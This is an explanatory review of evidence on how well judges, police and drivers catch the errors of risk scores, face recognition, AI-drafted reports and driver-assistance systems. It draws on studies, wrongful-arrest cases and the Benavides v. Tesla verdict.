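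The trial included no cases decided by the tool alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate limits on how well it would have done without a judge. For missed court dates and for violent crimes, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge had the printout. Following its recommendations would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse.

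The judge therefore passed the override test for those two outcomes. A judge who sees the recommendations and makes fewer errors than the tool must have been right in more than half of the overrides, since their decisions differ only in those cases.

The judge may have passed the test without much insight into individual defendants. When given the printout, the judge overrode the tool 232 times and was more lenient than the tool in 162 of those cases. About 70 per cent of all defendants kept their court dates, and only about 6 per cent committed a violent crime, so someone who was simply more lenient than the tool could have done well on a test that counts both kinds of error equally. Imai and colleagues likewise concluded that the tool's recommendations might be too severe unless a community considers a new crime very harmful.

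### Comparing judges at equal release rates

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk score since the mid-2000s. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants, and judges overrode it in 54 per cent of those cases. They overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release, and 18 per cent of all its recommendations.

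To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will match it on this measure, so a judge who does better or worse must be ranking them differently.

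This still requires an estimate of how often the people whom judges jailed would have committed misconduct if released. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the city assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people they released, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

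They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

The paper claims that the city could have lowered its rate of misconduct per released defendant by releasing everyone. The rate was 15.9 per cent among the people the judges released, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 14.7 per cent if nobody had gone to jail. But the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants, so there was misconduct in about 13 of every 100 cases, and releasing everyone would have raised that to about 15. The estimate of 14.7 per cent has a margin of error of about two points either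 way.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their use of information that the algorithm left out seems to have set them apart. They gave more weight to warning signs such as a threat to a victim. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

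The better and weaker judges didn't differ in experience, political party or whether they had a law degree. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

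The judges in this city had little chance to get information the algorithm lacked. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video from the jail. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might do better, although the extra information could also distract them.

This study and the Dane County study compared judges with algorithms in different ways, so their results can look opposite without either refuting the other. In the Dane County group without the printout, the judge required cash bail from 25 per cent of defendants, while following the tool would have meant requiring it from 36 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that extra severity against the tool. Angelova and colleagues removed any such difference by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. An algorithm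 can rank defendants by risk more accurately than a judge and still make more errors if officials have set the cut-off for jail or bail too low. The two studies also covered different places and tools.

### What judges know and how consistent they are

The better judges' advantage depends on useful facts that a score leaves out. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They tried to predict each magistrate's decisions with short sets of rules about factors such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. They did not study how magistrates respond to a risk score.

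Simple rules fit the decisions of most magistrates well, but between 2 and 33 per cent of each of these magistrates' decisions did not fit any good set of rules. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these exceptions and found an explanation for every one: a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. Human review is supposed to catch such data mistakes. The study can't show whether the exceptions were good decisions, because it compared magistrates' decisions with one another and not with what defendants did afterwards.

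When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Unless the cases differed in important ways that the data didn't record, either some of these decisions were mistakes or the magistrates applied different thresholds for risk.

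Such inconsistency is the main argument for giving algorithms more say. In a 2018 study of New York City, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more sophisticated algorithm than the PSA. They estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. New York's judges were releasing defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that they did more harm than good when they departed from their usual practice. These gains were simulated, and no court had let the algorithm make its decisions.

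### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law, HB 463, required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. Supporters hoped that judges would release more low-risk defendants. Green and Chen report in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that the law produced no significant and lasting increase in releases. Judges often overrode recommendations to release, and they relied on the tool less over time.

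The recommendations did have some influence. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that it changed the consequences of the decision for the judge, possibly including blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the tool's advice only if it recommended release. If so, a recommendation can change decisions without giving judges new information about the defendant.

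Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in a 2024 paper. Judges changed their sentencing at first but later relied on the tool less, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. It would also have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to older defendants', because youth raises the score.

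Judges in Virginia tended to be more lenient with young people than the tool recommended. These overrides may well have been wrong as predictions, since young people do reoffend more often, but the sentences may still have been right, because many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. The override test has no clear answer here, and a statistic that counted such sentences as errors would measure the wrong thing. The estimates are also tentative, because Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

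### Experiments with lay participants

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes because researchers can choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Green and Chen recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested, or that borrowers would fail to repay loans. For the court task, the researchers used records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released. Of these, 29.8 per cent later missed court or were rearrested. The researchers built a risk score from five facts about each person, such as age and earlier arrests, and showed it to participants in several ways.

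Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than having no score. But under every version, participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the score to how well it performed. Deciding when to override a score requires these abilities. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone.

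Green and Chen caution that laypeople may not behave like judges, who have training and decide such cases every day. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had both advantages, however, and still did worse than the algorithm. Participants in experiments also tend to see only tidy, relevant facts, while a real judge sees police reports and the defendant's demeanour, which may reveal something important or may only distract.

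### Why officials ignore or adjust scores

Interviews suggest that overrides often don't reflect a judgement that the score is wrong, although most of these studies treat them that way. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges and eight other people, including probation officers, about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

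Many of the judges did not clearly understand what the tool did. One telephoned a supervisor during the interview because they did not believe that their county used it. The tool also gave judges little useful information, because the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing them the risk score after years of public objections. For both low-risk and high-risk defendants, the form now showed only the words "Additional Information", which meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report. Judges already had settled habits about when to order these reports, which could take 60 days or more and might keep a low-risk person in jail longer.

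Some judges objected to risk scores in principle. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven thought that their own sentencing was better than other judges'. But most wanted more data at sentencing, and several supported other risk tools, so Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms is not the main reason judges neglected the tool. Only 17 per cent of the judges she contacted agreed to take part. They were probably more interested in the subject than most, which makes their neglect of the tool stronger evidence that other judges neglect it too.

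Officials can also change a score before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, many of them pretrial officers, who prepare risk reports for the courts. Virginia's bail tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, includes questions about employment and past drug abuse. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same office required 30. Officers also disagreed about what counted as drug abuse. One officer admitted changing the answers to these two questions for borderline defendants to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers.

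Under state guidelines, Virginia's pretrial officers should not override more than 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations. Some get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and arguing against it in a written note. Some of their reasons have little to do with the tool's accuracy. One officer recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a danger the tool doesn't measure. Another opposed bail for people charged with rape so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if the defendants offended again, and said of such cases, "let the judge override me".

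These practices complicate any study of judges, because a judge who follows a recommendation may be relying on answers an officer altered, and a judge who departs from one may be deferring to the officer's note. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial staff recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of jail, so the counts of judges' overrides include some that staff first proposed. Riley notes that Kentucky limits officers' influence by calculating its scores in central call centres, but officers there still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from the score.

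An override can also look like a good prediction when it has actually changed the outcome. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, who could supervise people more or less strictly than a risk score recommended. In 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between supervision levels, 55 per cent of people supervised more strictly than recommended were arrested again within three years, compared with 62 per cent of those supervised as recommended. The researchers concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while more lenient ones made no significant difference. The officers may have spotted people whose risk the score underestimated, or closer supervision may reduce reoffending whoever receives it. Powell works for the agency that employs the officers.

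### Race and overrides

Even when a tool treats two defendants alike, a judge may follow it for only one of them. According to Pruss, an earlier paper by Albright found that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The gap in releases between the two groups grew. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. Green and Chen's participants also responded to the score in racially biased ways.

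Other evidence shows little effect or points the other way. In Dane County, the printout had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, although it seemed to widen an existing gap between men and women. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail if released. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have had. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so there was no sign of a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. Pruss also describes a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Their overrides reduced the algorithm's gap between Black and white children.

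These findings are compatible, because people can add or remove bias when they depart from an algorithm. About two-thirds of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a racial gap at least as large as the algorithm's. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found little evidence that the effects of risk tools differed by race or ethnicity, but they also found few high-quality studies.

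Comparing people with the same score has its own weaknesses. Two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that a judge can see but the data omit, such as how badly a victim was hurt, so a gap in overrides is evidence of bias but not proof. Equal scores also may not mean equal risk, because a tool can be less accurate for one group, as the PSA's violence flag was for Black defendants in New Mexico.

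Geography can also affect the racial gap. Before Kentucky's law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be jailed before trial than urban and suburban ones, according to Stevenson's study as quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. If rural and urban judges respond differently to a new tool, and the racial makeup of their areas differs, the statewide gap can change even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. That change would still matter to the people in jail, but training individual judges to avoid bias would not fix it.

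### Do judges defer too much?

Green concluded in 2022 that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review sounds more reassuring. They found that risk scores have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much.

Green's argument and the review's are mostly compatible. Green's main concern is whether people can tell good advice from bad, while the review's reassurance is mostly about how often judges follow advice. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, and most of those judges would have done better to follow it, so they overrode it often but supervised it poorly. The review itself notes that little is known about when overrides help.

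Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the declining use of Virginia's tool should ease fears of automation bias, in which judges come to follow algorithms uncritically. The decline is evidence against the idea that judges gradually hand over their decisions, as drivers may do with a car that steers well. But officials can reject much of a tool's advice and still follow the advice that is wrong. The students in Skitka's study underrated their computer aid, yet followed most of its wrong instructions.

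Two results suggest that judges can also give a recommendation more weight than the information in it justifies, though neither shows blind deference. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to jail. Defendants just above and just below that cut-off should pose almost the same risk, so the drop probably reflects the advice itself. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendation but did not make measurably fewer errors.

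Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that nobody can correct an algorithm's errors. The Dane County judge passed the override test on two outcomes, and a minority of judges elsewhere beat the algorithm even at equal release rates. The claim that risk scores hardly change anything is also uncertain. The best evidence for no effect comes from one county, one tool and fewer than 2,000 cases. Viljoen and colleagues' review of 22 studies, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that risk tools were associated with small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

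## Do police officers catch the errors of face recognition and AI-drafted reports?

A judge can't find out in advance whether a risk score is right about a defendant. Police officers who use face recognition can often find out whether the person the software suggests is guilty, because the crime has already happened, but only if they look for evidence such as phone records, receipts or an alibi.

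### How a search works

An investigator starts with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's camera. The software turns the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of faces in a database, and returns the most similar faces in ranked order. An examiner compares these candidates with the probe image by eye and may pass one to the detective as a lead. The detective should then look for independent evidence that this person committed the crime.

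In sworn testimony published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), a Michigan State Police analyst described how she reviewed face recognition results. Each algorithm that returned results gave her 243 faces. She usually compared about the first 25 if the probe image was clear, and up to about 150 if it was poor, looking at details such as the nostrils and the position of the ears. She said she ignored the similarity score below each photograph, but she knew that the software listed the most likely candidates first.

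An officer's check of face recognition results is weak because the software has already picked out the faces that look most like the probe image. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the best match may still look convincing. A dark or blurred probe image makes this worse by hiding details that would rule people out.

Showing the candidate to a witness is a weaker check than it seems. In a photo line-up, the witness sees the candidate's picture among those of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the ACLU argued that police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, whereas the software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit. An innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than any filler does.

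Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 leads are right and 20 are look-alikes. If witnesses pick out 60 per cent of the culprits and 50 per cent of the look-alikes, 48 right leads and 10 wrong ones remain. The share of wrong leads falls only from 20 to about 17 per cent. Suppose instead that detectives check phone records, which place 60 per cent of the culprits but only 5 per cent of the look-alikes at the scene. That leaves 48 right leads and one wrong one, so only about 2 per cent are wrong. Phone records help more because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

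### Matching unfamiliar faces

People are much worse at matching photographs of strangers than they tend to think. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. With adult faces, participants made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although highly trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

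A suggested answer can also sway people who look carefully. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces matched. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier decision that the faces were the same or different. The labels did not affect how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they made volunteers more likely to give the answer on the label. This effect is closer to automation bias than to complacency.

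### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent images from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search. Robert Williams, a Black man, came ninth on one algorithm's list and did not appear on the other's. The analyst testified that she did nothing about his absence from the other list. She chose Williams as the lead and emailed her report, without the two lists, to a colleague, who agreed with it. The second check was therefore not independent of the first, which can also happen under the AI Act's two-person rule.

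The report carried a warning in capitals that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the ACLU filed for Williams, gives his side's account of how detectives got around that warning. No shop employee took part in a line-up, although a salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The detective instead showed photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She knew that face recognition had already produced a match, and she picked Williams while comparing the photographs with a still from the video.

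In the warrant request, the detective called the match a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief. A supervisor from the timekeeping office, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the request. Counting the analyst, her colleague and the contractor, six people could have stopped the case, but all the evidence they had came from the same poor footage.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture of the thief up to his own face. Williams told NPR, in an interview published by KUOW, that a detective said the computer must have "got it wrong, too". Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, but nobody had checked this. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

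The complaint also quotes Detroit's police chief at the time, who called the detective's work "sloppy" and guessed that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. If he was even roughly right, a Detroit detective should have expected most of its leads to be wrong.

### What Detroit changed

The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The new police rules appear in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

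Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, and must have some of it before they hold a photo line-up. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up, and the officer running it must not know which photograph shows the suspect. The lead report must list any other photographs of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, such a list might have prompted someone to ask why his expired driving licence had matched but his newer one had not. Police may run face recognition searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so shoplifting would no longer qualify. The department also agreed to audit arrests going back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

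The requirement for other evidence is probably the most valuable change. Detroit police told WXYZ that after the Williams case they had introduced a policy that required three separate sign-offs and treated a match as only a tip. Even so, in February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because of another false match.

### How many wrongful arrests?

Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of face recognition. Line-ups that included the person the software had suggested contributed to at least seven of these arrests. By June 2026 the ACLU's count had reached at least 15. These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many suspects never learn that a search led police to them. In one case, Yu and Wessler write, Maryland police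 concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people, and found that some officers seemed to "treat software suggestions as facts", as Fortune (2025) reports. According to Durden's *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests* (2025), the newspaper reviewed 75 police departments, obtained detailed records from 23, and found that 15 departments had arrested people on a face recognition match without independent evidence. Some of those people may have been guilty, but the police did not yet have good grounds for thinking so.

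Officers often had better evidence available. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. An officer photographed the security footage with his phone, and a search on those pictures returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a 93 per cent match. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the culprit was collecting an order he had placed in advance, but police never asked for the payment records. Number-plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in the town. The 93 per cent score measured only how alike the software found the two images, though it may have sounded like the chance that he was guilty.

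A casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger produced a driving licence with his photograph and a different name, but a police officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that he had conspired with someone at the state's vehicle licensing department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none.

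Written policies have not reliably prevented this. The rules of the police in Florence, Kentucky, treat a match only as a lead, according to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested over a forged cheque. He had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

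Police value these searches because they can produce a name when there are no other leads. Detroit's chief credited one with helping to catch the suspect in a 2019 triple shooting, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Racial Bias*. A rule requiring other evidence preserves much of this benefit, since a detective with the right name can usually find more evidence. But police do lose some cases in which the match is right and they find nothing else to support it.

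### Live face recognition in London

London provides better evidence of how often officers accept wrong matches. In live face recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. When it finds a match, officers in a control room compare the two pictures and decide whether colleagues should stop the person. Fussey and Murray observed six deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

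| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Matches eligible for analysis | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Officers were supposed to accept a match if it was more likely right than wrong. More than half of the people they stopped should therefore have been on the watchlist, but only 36 per cent were. They rejected no matches until the third deployment, by which time they had made six wrong stops. Briefings stressed human judgement, but at one an officer called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. At a later deployment, officers began stopping the person whenever the control room disagreed.

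Officers' doubts weren't reliable either. In two cases, officers in the control room were rejecting a match, or leaning towards rejecting it, when a colleague stopped the person and found it was correct. The similarity score was a better guide. Fussey and Murray give scores for 17 of the 22 stops. All six matches with a score above 0.60 were correct, compared with two of the eleven with lower scores. A stricter setting could have removed most of the errors before any officer saw them, but it would also have removed two correct matches, and these numbers are very small.

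Recent figures are far better. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, and that police arrested nobody because of a false alert. If each arrest followed a correct alert, only about one alert in a hundred was false. The improvement comes mainly from the software and its settings, because the system produces a false alert before any officer judges it. Officers left four of the ten people alone, so human review caught at most four of the errors.

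The Metropolitan Police said, after winning a court challenge to its use of live face recognition, that it had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology by 2026. It also reported more than 170 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, where crime was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier. That comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras, so the arrests are stronger evidence of usefulness. Officers using live face recognition can also check someone's identity on the spot before deciding whether to make an arrest, a safeguard that Williams lacked.

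### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police also use AI to write reports, which prosecutors and judges may rely on when deciding what to do with a suspect. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, turns the camera's audio into a first draft. The officer must read and correct the draft and remains responsible for the complete report, according to Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024). The magazine says American patrol officers spend 30 to 40 per cent of a shift on reports, so the tool could save them a lot of time.

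Unlike an examiner comparing strangers' faces, an officer reviewing a draft has the advantage of having been at the scene. But the US Justice Department's COPS Office explains that the software can't summarise what the video shows, so police encourage officers to describe events aloud. If a suspect silently drops a bag and the officer doesn't mention it, the draft will leave it out. Missing facts may be harder to notice than false statements. The students in Skitka's study likewise missed many of the events that their computer aid failed to announce.

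Evidence on whether AI drafting saves time is mixed. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. Officers may have used it for simpler incidents, which would exaggerate the difference. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial covering 755 reports by 85 officers, found no significant saving. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the software after three months, partly because reviewing the drafts used up time it had saved, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Checking a draft against a half-hour recording would take longer than the 15 minutes Fort Collins reported saving, so the savings may depend on a fairly quick review.

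Axon also tested quality by asking 24 outside experts to rate reports without telling them which ones the software had drafted. The software's reports scored better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity, according to Axon's *Draft One*. These measures did not include factual accuracy. In a newer study, 92 senior officers reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with the software. The ACLU considers the study further evidence that the software's benefits may be illusory.

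Whether officers catch the software's errors is harder to establish, because the original drafts were often not saved. EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the first draft once the officer had finished with it. Defence lawyers therefore could not tell which words came from the software, and police forces could not count their officers' corrections.

Two states have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. Utah's 2025 law requires a notice that AI helped write the report and a certification that the author has checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and the officer's signature, and it makes police keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. A signature doesn't show how carefully the officer read the report, but the saved drafts let a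 department count the errors its officers corrected. It can also count the errors they missed in a sample of final reports by checking those reports against the recordings.

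## Who is held responsible when supervision fails?

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report takes responsibility for all of it, including any errors the software made. A driver who switches on a Level 2 system takes similar responsibility for the car. If the supervisor misses an error and somebody gets hurt, courts may have to divide the blame between the supervisor and the people who designed or chose the system.

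### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes how people can wrongly hold someone responsible for an accident when that person had little control over the automated system involved. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

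One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Automatic pumps began adding water. The operators thought the reactor already had too much, so they cut the flow, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one. But it also faulted their training, their written procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents, none of which the operators controlled.

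Elish found a similar pattern in the history of aircraft autopilots, according to *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the University of Miami School of Law's summary of the paper. Attention stayed on the pilots' responsibility even as automatic systems took over more of the flying. She argues that both the law and ordinary intuition lead people to look for an individual to blame, even when several people and organisations share control.

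Misplaced blame is hard to identify because the operator has usually done something wrong. Blame is misplaced only if it exceeds the operator's share of control, and there is no agreed way to measure that share. A few famous accidents also can't show how often blame is misplaced. Court cases provide a rough test because they record who was charged and who had to pay.

### Prosecutions of supervisors

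After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, a prosecutor from another county reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

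This outcome partly fits Elish's argument. Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely, yet only the operator, Vasquez, was convicted. But Vasquez was looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road, and she had much more control over where she looked than over the system.

Ordinary drivers can face prosecution too. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. Neither driver went to prison, but plea bargains don't show whether the courts made any allowance for the automation.

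### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). One was the first trial over a claim that Autopilot caused a death. Two injured passengers had sought $400 million, Fortune (2023) reports.

Tesla's first major defeat came in Miami in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, where the system limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. While he pressed it, the car kept steering, but a message warned him that the cruise control would not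 brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee's evidence helped both sides. He admitted that reacting to stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But he also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Fast Company reports that he said, "I trusted the technology too much." Participants in the AutonoDrive experiment likewise knew their duty but expected too much of the car.

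Autopilot had also locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would probably have kept him off Autopilot that day.

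The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for, checked their attention only through the steering wheel, and did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and that the name "Autopilot" had misled them.

Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, looking away and ignoring its warnings. It said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the experts had not identified a comparable car with all three missing features. This defence is weaker for driver monitoring and road restrictions than for braking, because General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, which monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways.

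Tesla had a stronger argument about what caused the crash. The victims' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. The evidence about marketing was also mixed. McGee had probably watched a video of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel, but there was no evidence that he had heard the more extravagant claims of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Cummings had no data showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, though even a small share of a large number of owners can cause many crashes.

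The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett, a law firm. McGee had already settled with the victims separately, as Fortune (2025) reports. The table shows what the verdict required Tesla to pay.

| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
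| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

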